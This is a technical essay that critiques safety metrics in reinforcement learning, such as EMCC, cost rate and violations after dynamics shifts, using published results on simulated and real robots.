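A more general solution is to treat the whole adaptation as one trial. An experimenter can reset the agent, repeat the shift with a new seed, and record whether the run includes any violation. The runs are independent even though the episodes within them aren't. But studies usually have few runs. With five seeds and no violations, the upper 95% limit on the chance that an adaptation includes a violation is 45%. With three seeds, it is 63%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 violation-free runs, which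 is practical in a fast simulator but very unlikely to be practical on hardware.

### Consecutive unsafe steps

An episode's cost is also a sum, so it doesn't distinguish consecutive violations from scattered ones. A motor that overheats on 200 steps in a row may burn out, whereas one that overheats on 200 scattered steps may have time to cool. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) proposed a metric for this difference, expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC).

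For an episode τ with T_τ steps, let m_τ be the length of its longest unbroken run of unsafe steps. Learning algorithms collect episodes in batches, and for a batch *D* the metric takes the largest share of an episode that such a run occupies. EMCC is the average over batches:

$$\mathrm{MCC}_D = \max_{\tau \in D} \frac{m_\tau}{T_\tau}, \qquad \mathrm{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{MCC}_D\big].$$

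The full calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a part of training. Eckel and colleagues divide it into thirds, so that later behaviour can't affect the value for the first third.
2. For every episode in that part, find the longest run of unsafe steps and divide it by the episode's length.
3. For every batch, keep only the largest of these shares.
4. Keep the highest fraction α of the batch values. The published results use α = 0.1.
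5. Average the values that remain.

The fourth step turns the metric into a CVaR over batches. Without it, the fifth step averages all the batch values and gives the plain EMCC.

Eckel and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small task, Circle2D, in which the agent tries to get close to the centre of a circle without entering a forbidden area. Two of their example paths have similar total costs, but the longest unsafe run is 8 steps in one and 3 in the other. If both episodes last the full 50 steps, these runs take up 8/50 = 0.16 and 3/50 = 0.06 of their episodes. The plain EMCC is 0.11 if the episodes are in separate batches, but 0.16 if they are in the same batch, where the second episode has no effect on the result.

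EMCC cannot be calculated for agents A, B and C because their episode costs don't record the order of the steps. A's first episode could have a share of 0.2, if all 200 unsafe steps were consecutive, or 0.001, if no two were. To calculate EMCC, an experimenter needs to save the cost of every step.

Eckel and colleagues prefer short violations because, they argue, a long violation does more harm than a few brief ones, and an agent learns more about where the safe region ends by staying near its edge. The first reason applies better to overheating and speeding than to collisions, where one step of contact may do all the damage. The second concerns how well the agent learns, so it doesn't show that the exploration was safer.

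### How batch size distorts EMCC

On-policy algorithms learn only from episodes run with the current policy, so they collect a batch before each update. Off-policy algorithms store and reuse old experience, so they can update after every episode. In Eckel and colleagues' experiments, the on-policy methods collected 10 episodes per batch, or 20 on one task, and the off-policy methods collected one. The metric takes the maximum within each batch, and the maximum over ten episodes is usually higher than the value for one.

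Suppose several agents behave identically. In 99% of episodes, the longest unsafe run takes up 0.1 of the episode, and in the other 1% it takes up 0.5. The episodes are independent. Their values would be:

| Episodes per batch | EMCC, all batches | EMCC, worst 10% of batches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

With α = 0.1, the on-policy agent appears more than three times as dangerous as the off-policy one, although the robots behave identically. The difference comes from batch size. When each batch contains one episode, the metric covers the worst 10% of episodes. With ten episodes per batch, it keeps one episode from each of the worst 10% of batches, which is only 1% of all episodes.

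Larger batches always bias EMCC upward. Batch size may therefore fully explain why an on-policy method, which uses larger batches, has a higher EMCC than an off-policy one, but it can't explain a lower EMCC. This affects how to interpret the published benchmark, which reports EMCC for both kinds of method side by side.

Chan and colleagues identified a similar problem in one of their own metrics, which measures how far performance has fallen from its highest point so far. They warn that its values can be compared only between experiments that evaluate the agent equally often. A simple fix for EMCC is to skip the third step, pool the shares from all episodes, and average the worst 10% of them. The result is then 0.14 for every agent in the table.

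### Other weaknesses of EMCC

Eckel and colleagues defend dividing by episode length because an episode that ends early can have a deceptively low cost. If a robot is unsafe for 10 consecutive steps and falls on step 20, its cost is only 10, but its share of unsafe steps is 0.5. A robot that is unsafe for 100 consecutive steps out of 1,000 has a share of 0.1, so EMCC rates the first robot as five times as bad. But if the violation is a motor overload and the motor burns out after one second, the longer violation is worse. At 50 steps per second, it lasts two seconds, while the shorter one lasts 0.2 seconds. Reporting the longest run in seconds as well as the share would cover both cases.

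A single safe step also ends a run. An agent that repeats four unsafe steps and one safe step throughout a 50-step episode is unsafe on 40 steps, but its longest run is 4 steps, so its share is 4/50 = 0.08. An agent with only one run of 8 unsafe steps has a share of 0.16. EMCC ranks the first agent as safer, even though it has five times as many unsafe steps. A motor would hardly cool in one step, so for overheating it would make sense to merge runs separated by only a few safe steps. EMCC also ignores intensity, so a step slightly over the speed limit counts the same as one at twice the limit.

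Splitting training into thirds helps with learning from scratch but is too coarse to show how an agent behaves just after a shift. A Circle2D run lasts a million steps, so each third contains about 6,600 full-length episodes. With one episode per batch, the worst 10% are 660 episodes. If three episodes just after a shift were unsafe on every step, and the other 657 were unsafe on 10% of steps, the EMCC would be 0.104, compared with 0.1 without those three. To see how an agent behaved over the 20 episodes after a shift, an engineer could instead list the longest stretch of consecutive unsafe steps in each one.

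## Rankings under several metrics on the same training runs

The costs of agents A, B and C are invented. To find out whether rankings of real agents also depend on the metric, we need studies that report several metrics for the same runs. Most such studies train agents from scratch in an environment that doesn't change, so the runs below contain no shift. They show how much a ranking depends on the metric, but not which method adapts best.

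Researchers can't always add missing metrics later. Some of the training logs behind *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, for example, omit the costs of individual episodes, so nobody can calculate CVaR from them.

### Five algorithms on two tasks

In 2024, Eckel and colleagues published a small benchmark that reports final cost, cost rate and EMCC (their metric for long unbroken violations) for the same runs of five algorithms. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO are on-policy, and CPO is designed to keep each policy update within the cost limit. The other three are off-policy. SAC-Lagrangian uses the usual Lagrangian penalty, SAC-LB replaces it with a smooth barrier, and WCSAC applies the limit to the half of outcomes with the highest cost instead of the mean.

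On the task SafetyPointGoal1, a simple robot drives to a series of goals and has to avoid hazards on the way. Each algorithm trained for 10 million steps with a cost limit of 25. The results are averages over three seeds:

| | Final return | Final cost | Cost rate | EMCC, first third of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | −1.57 | 27.07 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| CPO | −0.36 | 42.60 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
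| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.73 | 57.07 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| SAC-LB | 26.41 | 64.60 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| WCSAC | −5.09 | 42.03 | 0.16 | 0.47 |

TRPO-Lagrangian has the lowest final cost, CPO has the lowest cost rate, and SAC-Lagrangian and SAC-LB tie for the lowest EMCC. None of the five algorithms meets the limit.

The larger batches of the on-policy methods inflate their EMCC, which may explain why SAC-Lagrangian beats CPO on this metric. But algorithms with equal batch sizes also rank differently depending on the metric. TRPO-Lagrangian has a lower final cost than CPO but does worse on cost rate and EMCC. WCSAC has a lower final cost than SAC-Lagrangian, but its cost rate is more than twice as high and its EMCC is more than four times as high.

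Over 10 million steps, the gap in cost rate between TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO comes to about 400,000 unsafe steps. If both kept their final costs after training, TRPO-Lagrangian would need about 26,000 more episodes to make up the difference. (Rounding in the published cost rates allows anything from 19,000 to 32,000.)

On SafetyHopperVelocity, a one-legged robot has to hop forward without exceeding a speed limit. Here both on-policy methods meet the cost limit:

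| | Final return | Final cost | Cost rate | EMCC in each third of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 867.67 | 15.10 | 0.17 | 0.85, 0.46, 0.24 |
| CPO | 531.26 | 18.73 | 0.12 | 0.79, 0.31, 0.18 |

If a study reported only final results, TRPO-Lagrangian would rank ahead on both return and safety, and readers wouldn't see that it took about 500,000 more unsafe steps during training. Under the rules that Ray and colleagues proposed for comparing agents that meet the limit, neither algorithm dominates, because TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return but also the higher cost rate.

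The ranking also depends on which part of training is measured. On this task, SAC-Lagrangian has the lowest EMCC of the five in the first third of training, 0.61, and the highest in the last third, 0.97. By then, it violated the constraint almost continuously in its worst episodes. It presumably looked safer early on because it hadn't yet learned to hop fast.

### How much could be noise

Eckel and colleagues tested each trained policy for ten episodes, so each final cost for these two tasks is an average over 30 episodes. Their tables have no error bars.

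On SafetyPointGoal1, the final costs of TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO differ by 15.5 per episode, or about 466 unsafe steps across 30 episodes. If episodes last 1,000 steps, as they do in Safety Gym, one robot stuck in a hazard for half an episode could account for the whole difference. This is plausible because the costliest half of CPO's test episodes had a mean cost of 85.2, exactly twice its overall mean, so the other half had no cost. With costs this uneven, ten episodes per policy are too few.

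More test episodes would reduce the uncertainty much less for the hopping robot. The half of TRPO-Lagrangian's test episodes with the highest costs averaged 15.2, compared with 15.1 across all episodes, so each policy behaved almost identically every time. The uncertainty comes mainly from having only three trained policies per algorithm.

*CRAX* measured how much the number of seeds matters by training eight algorithms with 20 seeds each. The 95% confidence interval for the final score extended about 90% of the mean in either direction with two seeds, 40% with three, and 22% with five. If the hopping results were as uncertain as the three-seed average in *CRAX*, TRPO-Lagrangian's return could be from about 520 to 1,215 and CPO's from about 320 to 740, so their order would be uncertain. Three seeds can also produce a misleadingly narrow interval. On two of the *CRAX* tasks, the interval was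 narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first few runs happened to agree.

Tuning can also change how the algorithms rank. On a box-pushing task in *CRAX*, tightening the limit on how far each update can move the policy raised three algorithms' returns from 25–34 to about 81. That put them ahead of FOCOPS, which had been among the best on navigation tasks.

The evidence that the metrics disagree is therefore stronger than the evidence for the rankings themselves. Even if another three seeds reversed the order of TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO on final cost, readers still couldn't infer the cost rate from final cost.

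### A low EMCC from crossing the unsafe zone

In Circle2D, Eckel and colleagues' small task with a forbidden circle, an agent can get a low EMCC by breaking its constraint quickly. The cost limit is 5 unsafe steps in an episode of up to 50. The best safe route follows the edge of the circle to a corridor on the far side. These are the results for the third of the task's four levels:

| | Final cost | Cost rate | EMCC, last third of training |
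|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 9.00 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| CPO | 4.94 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 6.32 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| SAC-LB | 0 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| WCSAC | 3.49 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

TRPO-Lagrangian learned to go straight through the forbidden area. Its highest-cost test episodes had the same mean cost as all its test episodes, so every crossing took nine steps. Nine of 50 steps is 0.18, which is exactly its EMCC. It broke the limit in every test episode yet has the best EMCC of the five, while SAC-LB has the worst EMCC and a final cost of zero.

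The metric does reveal a real problem with SAC-LB. In the worst tenth of its late training episodes, the longest violation lasted more than half the episode on average. SAC-LB's training was more dangerous if a robot can tolerate nine unsafe steps in a row but not 28. But TRPO-Lagrangian had nearly twice as many unsafe steps in total, so its training was more dangerous if each step could injure someone.

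Eckel and colleagues recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve. A low, steady EMCC and a steady cost above the limit suggest that the agent has stopped exploring and settled on an unsafe policy. TRPO-Lagrangian's return of −4.23 also indicates an unsafe policy, because the best safe policy can reach only about −11. The agent must have taken a forbidden shortcut.

EMCC is more informative on the hardest level, where CPO and WCSAC have the same cost rate, 0.11. WCSAC has a lower final cost (0.01, compared with 8.28) but a higher EMCC in the last third (0.50, compared with 0.20). Batch size can't explain the EMCC gap, since CPO's larger batches raise its EMCC. WCSAC produced the safer policy, although CPO's violations were shorter during learning.

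### Averages over many tasks

A benchmark with many tasks reduces the influence of any one of them, but an average can hide where a difference comes from. Ray and colleagues averaged their 2019 Safety Gym results over 18 environments, with three seeds in each. They divided every result by that of PPO, an algorithm that ignores cost, and counted only the excess over the limit as final violation. Their two Lagrangian methods compare as follows:

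| Environments | Final violation, PPO-Lagrangian | Final violation, TRPO-Lagrangian | Cost rate, PPO-Lagrangian | Cost rate, TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 0.026 | 0.018 | 0.245 | 0.265 |
| Point robot | 0.054 | 0.014 | 0.278 | 0.274 |
| Car robot | 0.004 | 0.022 | 0.238 | 0.244 |
| Doggo robot | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.218 | 0.277 |

Over all 18 environments, TRPO-Lagrangian ends training with less violation, but PPO-Lagrangian has the lower cost rate. The two metrics agree within each robot type: TRPO-Lagrangian is better on both with the Point robot, and PPO-Lagrangian is better on both with the Car robot.

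Nearly all of PPO-Lagrangian's overall advantage in cost rate comes from the four-legged Doggo, which learned nothing useful under that algorithm. With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian's return was 0.0% of PPO's, and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 5.4%.

Ray and colleagues recommend a subset of six environments for researchers with less computing power. On that subset, both metrics rank the methods in the same order: TRPO-Lagrangian has the lower final violation and the lower cost rate (0.322, compared with 0.323). A lab that ran only those six environments would have missed the disagreement between the metrics.

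CPO's rank also varies between benchmarks. Its cost rate in Safety Gym was more than twice that of either Lagrangian method, but Eckel and colleagues found it had the lowest cost rate on all three of their robot tasks.

*GUARD* (2023) likewise reports each method's return, cost and cost rate as fractions of the results for TRPO, which has no constraint. These fractions can be averaged across tasks with different scales, but readers can't tell from them whether an agent met its limit. A cost 0.2 times that of TRPO could be acceptable on an easy task and far too high on a hard one.

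*CRAX* has the newest results of this kind, from June 2026. It compares seven methods for handling cost, plus PPO, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, for 24 tasks in all, with ten seeds and 128 test episodes. The winner of each task is the method with the highest return among those that meet the cost limit of 25. P3O, which steadily raises its penalty while the agent violates the constraint, won the most tasks, 8, but met the limit on only 17. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on 23 tasks and won 2.

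Both counts come from tests of finished policies, so they leave out violations during training. Someone who trains in a simulator might reasonably choose P3O for its returns, after checking that it meets the limit on their task. Neither count is enough to choose a method for a robot that has to learn on the factory floor.

### Inactive agents

An inactive agent can look safe, like the Ant lying on its back. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest measurements of this effect. Its method, CAP, plans with a learned model of the environment. CAP adds a penalty to the predicted cost wherever the model is uncertain, then raises the penalty if the real cost exceeds the limit and lowers it if it doesn't.

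Ma and colleagues counted the training episodes that exceeded the limit. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with a limit on its speed, the results were:

| | Training steps | Final return | Final cost (limit 152) | Training episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | 100,000 | 1,456 | 144.3 | 1.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 100,000 | 670 | 97.6 | 0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | 1,437 | 150.7 | 108.0 |

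After equal amounts of training, PPO-Lagrangian had no violations and a lower cost than CAP. Ma and colleagues explain that it looked safer because it hadn't yet learned to run, so it couldn't exceed the speed limit. By the time it ran about as well as CAP, it had exceeded the limit in 108 episodes.

Part of that gap comes from PPO-Lagrangian's longer training. At 1,000 steps per episode, CAP broke the limit in 1.7% of its episodes and PPO-Lagrangian in 10.8%. PPO-Lagrangian therefore had about 64 times as many violating episodes as CAP, but only about 6 times the share. The count better measures what it takes to produce a running robot, because needing ten times as much experience is part of PPO-Lagrangian's disadvantage.

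The PPO-Lagrangian agent never became active in a car-racing task where the cost limit was zero and every step on which a wheel skidded had a cost of 1. It had about 101 unsafe episodes in its first 200,000 steps and none in the next 800,000. Its final cost was zero, but its return was −3.2, worse than the 3.9 from random driving. CAP reached a return of 21.7 with about 93 unsafe episodes, and FOCOPS reached 23.4 with 581.

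Ma and colleagues also found that an average cost can look safe while violations accumulate. They ran versions of CAP with a fixed penalty on 100 randomly generated grids. From the second round of training onward, the average cost over the grids was within the limit, but the number of unsafe policies kept rising. The same penalty was too weak on some grids and too strong on others, and the overly cautious runs offset the unsafe ones in the average. The adaptive version had no violations on any grid.

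### Comparing agents at the same return

One way to avoid rewarding inactivity is to count violations up to the point where each agent reaches the same return. If N(R) is the first episode at which an agent's recent mean return reaches a target *R*, its total cost up to then is

$$S(R) = \sum_{k=1}^{N(R)} C_k.$$

On HalfCheetah, CAP scores at most 1.7 and PPO-Lagrangian at most 108 when the metric counts unsafe episodes until the agent reaches a target of about 1,440, instead of summing costs. These are upper limits because either agent may have reached the target before its last episode. If an agent never reaches the target, as with PPO-Lagrangian in the racing car environment, the table should list "not reached" beside its total cost rather than give it a good safety score.

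Researchers can also compare finished policies at the same return, but this requires more than one result per method. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained PPO on eight tasks with 25 fixed penalties between 0.1 and 10, using ten seeds for each. Larger penalties lower both return and cost. Plotting return against cost for all 25 penalties produces a trade-off curve that approximates the highest return available at each cost.

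The curve shows how much return would be lost under a tighter limit. On a task where a robot drives in circles, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 20 and then nearly flat. Lowering the limit from 100 to 50 would therefore reduce return only a little, while lowering it from 20 to 10 would reduce it a lot.

SafetyPointGoal1 is one of the eight tasks, so Eckel and colleagues' results can be compared with the curve. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest final cost there, 27.07, with a return of −1.57. Spoor and colleagues got a return of 22.83 at a cost of 25.52 with the standard Lagrangian method. An agent could therefore learn the task at a similar cost, so TRPO-Lagrangian's low return was not a necessary trade-off for safety. SAC-Lagrangian had a much higher final cost, 57.07, but it had learned the task, with a return of 25.73. The comparison is approximate because Spoor and colleagues trained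 for 35 million steps instead of 10 million and used larger networks.

A curve also separates two kinds of failure that a pass-or-fail test does not distinguish. With a limit of 10 on the same task, the PID Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues finished with a cost of 27.47, nearly three times the limit. Its return of 22.34 was close to what the standard method earned at a similar cost under a limit of 25, so it had found a reasonable trade-off even though it missed its target. TRPO-Lagrangian failed in the other way, coming close to its target but earning almost no return for the cost.

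The best method changes with the limit as well. In the circle task, these were the final returns, with costs in brackets:

| | Limit of 10 | Limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed penalty | 43.4 (3.9) | 45.2 (4.8) |
| Standard Lagrangian | 42.4 (9.6) | 41.8 (19.9) |
| PID Lagrangian | 41.3 (4.1) | 46.1 (23.4) |

All six results meet their limits. The PID method has the lowest return at a limit of 10 and the highest at 25, although some of these differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend testing each task at two or three limits from both steep and flat parts of its curve. For SafetyPointGoal1 they suggest 15 and 40, so that the ranking would no longer depend only on the usual limit of 25.

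A higher cost limit doesn't always increase return. On the hopping task, the standard Lagrangian method earned a return of about 1,683 with limits of both 25 and 400, but its cost rose from 24.5 to 357.8. The two policies would therefore tie if ranked by return alone.

These curves use only the last 5% of training, so they leave out earlier violations. For a study of adaptation, the horizontal axis could instead show the total cost since the shift, with one curve per method as its return recovers. An experimenter should choose the target return beforehand, perhaps as a share of the robot's return before the shift. The target must also be achievable, since a robot with two working legs may never run as fast as it did on four.

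## Fine-tuning and continual learning after the dynamics change

Few studies change the dynamics partway through training and count the violations that follow. Coursey and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments of this kind, with robots that lose and regain their legs and a robot arm that switches between household tasks.

### Robots that lose and regain their legs

The simulated Ant goes through eight periods of a million steps each. It has all its legs in four, no back legs in two and no front legs in two, so five periods repeat an earlier condition. The two-legged HalfCheetah, whose speed limit here is 3.2096 metres per second, goes through the same sequence with one leg missing at a time. The agents are told when the condition changes, so the results don't include any delay in detecting it.

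Coursey and colleagues trained eight algorithms with five seeds each. PPO ignores cost. CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and CPPO-PID (PPO with the PID penalty of Stooke and colleagues) have a cost limit of 25. PPO+EWC adds elastic weight consolidation, and experience replay mixes old data into every update. The other two, Safe EWC and CF-EWC, are new. Experience replay ran out of memory on the Ant and the robot arm, so those have results for only seven algorithms.

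For each condition, they add up the costs over all training in it and divide by the number of times the robot visits it. The published total cost is the average over the conditions. On the Ant, the four methods designed for safety have almost the same final return (± is the standard deviation):

| | Final return | Total cost per visit |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2,709 ± 118 | 886 ± 86 |
| Safe EWC | 2,690 ± 72 | 312 ± 66 |
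| CPPO-PID | 2,689 ± 93 | 801 ± 83 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2,676 ± 95 | 1,010 ± 369 |

The returns differ by only 33 points, less than half the smallest standard deviation, while the highest total cost is more than three times the lowest. Because the returns are so close, inactivity can't explain Safe EWC's low cost. Ranking the methods by return alone would put CPO first, but by a meaningless margin.

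The match is less exact in individual conditions. Without its back legs, the Ant earned a return of 2,634 under CPO and 2,385 under Safe EWC, with total costs of 914 and 259. Safe EWC was still much safer, but its return was about 9% lower.

The three methods that don't penalize unsafe steps (PPO, PPO+EWC and CF-EWC) had average rewards between 3,282 and 3,740 and total costs between 9,181 and 11,209. Because the reward rises with speed, training without a penalty gave the agents no incentive to slow down.

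### A stricter target or a better memory

Safe EWC modifies PPO by subtracting five times the cost from the reward and using elastic weight consolidation to protect parameters that mattered in earlier conditions. Either change could explain its low total cost.

The penalty sets a much stricter target than the other safe methods use. The Ant's reward rises by one for each extra metre per second, so an unsafe step is worthwhile only if the Ant runs at more than about 7.6 metres per second. The best policy under this reward would hardly ever exceed the speed limit. CPO and the Lagrangian methods are allowed a cost of up to 25 per episode, and their objectives don't reward keeping it further below 25.

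An experimenter could separate the two explanations by training PPO with the same penalty but without elastic weight consolidation. Coursey and colleagues didn't include that agent, but their other results suggest that the penalty accounts for most of the reduction in cost. Adding elastic weight consolidation alone lowered PPO's total cost from 7,368 to 6,423 on the HalfCheetah and raised it from 9,181 to 11,062 on the Ant. Adding the penalty as well lowered the total to 393 on the HalfCheetah and 312 on the Ant.

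Coursey and colleagues also tried adding the penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, instead of subtracting it from the reward. The results match those of PPO+EWC to the last published digit for return, forgetting and cost. The penalty probably had no effect, because a recorded cost is a constant, and adding a constant to the loss doesn't affect how the algorithm changes the parameters. Coursey and colleagues suggest instead that the penalty was too weak compared with the other terms.

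CF-EWC is designed to protect safe behaviour without a penalty. When estimating a parameter's importance, it divides each step's contribution by 1 + c, where c is the step's cost. For the Ant and the HalfCheetah, c is 0 or 1, so an unsafe step still counts half as much as a safe one. CF-EWC had the highest total cost on the Ant.

### Averages over conditions and visits

On the HalfCheetah, the lowest average doesn't belong to the method with the lowest cost after damage:

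| | Intact | No front leg | No back leg | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 832 | 39 | 615 | 496 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,075 | 119 | 536 | 577 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,611 | 77 | 803 | 831 |
| Safe EWC | 433 | 359 | 387 | 393 |

Safe EWC ranks first because of its low cost on the intact robot. Over the two damaged conditions alone, its cost averages 373, compared with 327 for both CPO and CPPO-PID. Ranking the methods only by cost after a leg fails would therefore reverse the published order.

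Five seeds aren't enough to establish the reversed order either. Safe EWC's standard deviations in the damaged conditions are 613 and 607, both larger than the means. Because a cost can't be negative, standard deviations this large usually mean that a few runs went very badly. Four runs totaling 85 each and one totaling 1,455 would produce the same mean and standard deviation as Safe EWC's in the condition without the front leg. Listing all five totals would take little space and give readers much more information. The result on the Ant is firmer, because Safe EWC had the lowest total in every condition and its standard deviations were all 90 or less.

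Dividing by the number of visits hides whether the agent improved. An agent with totals of 900 on the first visit and 100 on the second averages 500, and so does an agent with 500 on both. Only the first agent has learned to cope with the damage, and a study of continual learning needs to distinguish the two. The totals also include the first intact period, when the robot is first learning to run rather than adapting to a shift.

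Coursey and colleagues tabulate final return but not final cost. Their plots show cost throughout training, but without a final value for each method, readers can't tell whether the method with the lowest total cost also had the safest policy at the end.

### The unit of the totals

The paper doesn't state the unit of total cost, and the numbers look too small to be counts of unsafe steps. On the intact HalfCheetah, PPO had a final return of 3,892 and a total cost of 20,007 per visit. The reward is the robot's speed minus a penalty for large actions, so over 1,000 steps this return requires an average speed of at least 3.89 metres per second, well above the limit. A robot that exceeded the limit on half its steps would have 20,000 unsafe steps after only 40 episodes, and each visit lasts 1,000 episodes.

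The sum may be of average episode costs, with one entry for each batch of training data. If a batch contained 20,000 steps, for example, a visit would have 50 entries, and the Ant's average episode cost would be about 6 for Safe EWC and between 16 and 20 for the other three safe methods. Those values would be plausible for methods with a limit of 25, but the unit can only be confirmed by checking the code.

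The rankings still hold if every algorithm used the same unit, but readers can't compare the totals with the cost limit. If the explanation above is right, all four methods met the limit on average, and much of the difference between 312 and 1,010 may be cost the limit allowed.

### A robot arm that avoids its task

In the third benchmark, Safe Continual World, a robot arm closes a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats all three tasks. Each task lasts two million steps. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal, and the cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, up to 90 when it lies on its side.

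| | Success rate | Total cost per visit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89% | 112,210 |
| PPO+EWC | 88% | 130,253 |
| CPO | 85% | 68,818 |
| CF-EWC | 79% | 126,259 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 25,014 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 12% | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1% | 18,057 |

CPPO-PID has the lowest total cost and almost never completes a task. CPO has nearly four times the cost but succeeds 85% of the time, so it is the only safe method here that an engineer could use. CPPO-PID also has the best forgetting score, −0.618. This score is the success the agent lost between visits divided by the success it gained through training, and both are close to zero for CPPO-PID.

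The choice of limit may have contributed to the low success rates. Coursey and colleagues kept the limit at 25 because a tilt of 25 degrees should be acceptable. But in a CMDP the limit applies to the sum of the costs in an episode, and these episodes last 500 steps. If the algorithms applied it that way, they allowed an average tilt of only 0.05 degrees, and a mug lying flat for a single step would exceed the limit. Safe EWC doesn't use the limit, but its penalty subtracts 450 from the reward for each step the mug lies flat.

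The results for individual tasks are even less favourable to the safe methods. On the button task, PPO had the lowest total cost of all seven methods, 4,296, and succeeded every time. Safe EWC had a total cost of 42,172 and succeeded 39% of the time, and PPO-Lagrangian had a total cost of 121,709 and succeeded 28% of the time. About 86% of PPO's cost across the three tasks came from the faucet task, which comes first in the sequence, so much of that cost may come from learning to control the arm at all rather than from adapting.

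These differences are uncertain because the standard deviation exceeds the mean for six of the seven methods. PPO's overall total, for example, is 112,210 ± 245,724.

### Cost spikes when the task changes

CPO's cost rose sharply when the task changed from the faucet to the button, and again when the button task returned, but Safe EWC's cost did not. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgot its safety constraint when the reward changed.

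The second spike is better evidence of forgetting than the first. On the first visit, CPO had never pushed the button, so it had no safe method to forget and had to try new movements near the mug. Safe EWC may have avoided the spikes partly because it attempted less, and Coursey and colleagues acknowledge that it probably prioritized safety over performance.

CPO's violations spiked after the dynamics changed, but its total cost on the button task was 8,388, about a fifth of Safe EWC's. Safe EWC looks better if the danger comes from a burst of violations just after a change, while CPO looks better if every tilt of the mug matters equally. CPO also pushed the button every time.

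The paper shows the spikes only in plots, so readers can't compare their size across all the methods. Coursey and colleagues already calculate a forgetting metric for return, which compares the last 20 episodes of one visit to a task with the first 20 of the next visit. Applying it to cost would measure how much safety the agent lost between visits, without any more training. The return metric can't replace this measurement, because on the Ant, CPO forgot far more return than PPO-Lagrangian (0.303 compared with 0.001 on their normalized scale) but had a lower total cost.

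### Falls during fine-tuning

Falls are easier to interpret than sums of tilt. *SLowRL* (Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues, 2026) counts falls while fine-tuning policies that learned in simulation to make a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, trot and jump. The dynamics change when the policies move to a different simulator or to the real robot, where contact with the ground works differently.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the network. SLowRL keeps the trained weights fixed and learns a small correction to each layer:

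$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

W₀ is the layer's original weight matrix, with *d* rows and *k* columns. In the version that worked best, B is a single column of *d* numbers and A is a single row of *k* numbers. A 256-by-256 layer then has 512 adjustable numbers instead of 65,536. B starts at zero, so the robot begins with exactly the behaviour it learned in simulation.

SLowRL also has a safety filter that checks the robot's state at every step. If the filter predicts that the robot will tilt too far, a recovery policy takes over and returns it to a stable stance. Daneshmand and colleagues mention Recovery RL, an earlier approach in which a learned safety critic intervenes in dangerous states, and warn that a critic trained in simulation may be inaccurate in the real world. SLowRL's recovery policy is also trained in simulation, but its safe region is designed by hand.

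The failures include falls, collisions and breaches of joint limits, averaged over four runs:

| | Trot | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning without safety mechanisms | 14.25 | 69 |
| Full fine-tuning with safety mechanisms | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| SLowRL | 0 | 2 |

SLowRL had the fewest failures and also learned fastest, so its safety didn't come from inactivity. On the real robot, it raised the mean reward for jumping from −19 to −7 in 60 minutes, while full fine-tuning with the safety mechanisms levelled off near −15. In simulation, it regained the original performance 38% sooner for trotting and 55% sooner for jumping.

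However, Daneshmand and colleagues don't specify whether the failures happened in simulation or on the real robot, so the failures and the real-robot returns may come from different runs. Their text also doesn't match their table. In the text, they report 27 failures for jumping under full fine-tuning with safety mechanisms, where the table has 17.5, and they claim that SLowRL had no failures. I trust the large differences between methods more than the exact counts.

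With no failures in four runs, the upper 95% confidence limit on the chance that a fine-tuning run includes a failure is still 53%. It also isn't clear how much each part of SLowRL contributes. The safety mechanisms roughly halved the failures for trotting, and restricting the update removed the rest, but the restricted update was never tested without the filter.

Daneshmand and colleagues also measured how abruptly the robot's commands changed from step to step. SLowRL reduced this by 88.9% for trotting, compared with 38.9% for full fine-tuning. They take this as evidence that SLowRL moved more smoothly during fine-tuning, but the percentages compare only the start and the end, so they would miss violent jerking in between. It would also be useful to know how many times the recovery policy took over, since a robot can avoid falls by spending most of its time recovering.

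### Violation rates after a switch

An experimenter can also divide the time after a shift into windows and measure the violation rate in each. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a simulated car that has to merge onto a highway while traffic conditions change. The paper's method forecasts how much conditions are about to change and compares the forecast with changes from which the agent has recovered safely before. If the forecast change is larger, the method tightens both a penalty that discourages risky actions during learning and a shield that replaces a risky action with the least risky one available.

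The experiment compared four versions over ten seeds. The values are percentages of unsafe steps:

| | First 1,000 steps after a switch | Steps 3,000 to 5,000 after a switch | Worst 1,000 consecutive steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.90 | 6.98 | 8.40 |
| Penalty only | 5.60 | 5.98 | 4.15 |
| Shield only | 5.10 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Both | 4.40 | 4.02 | 5.35 |

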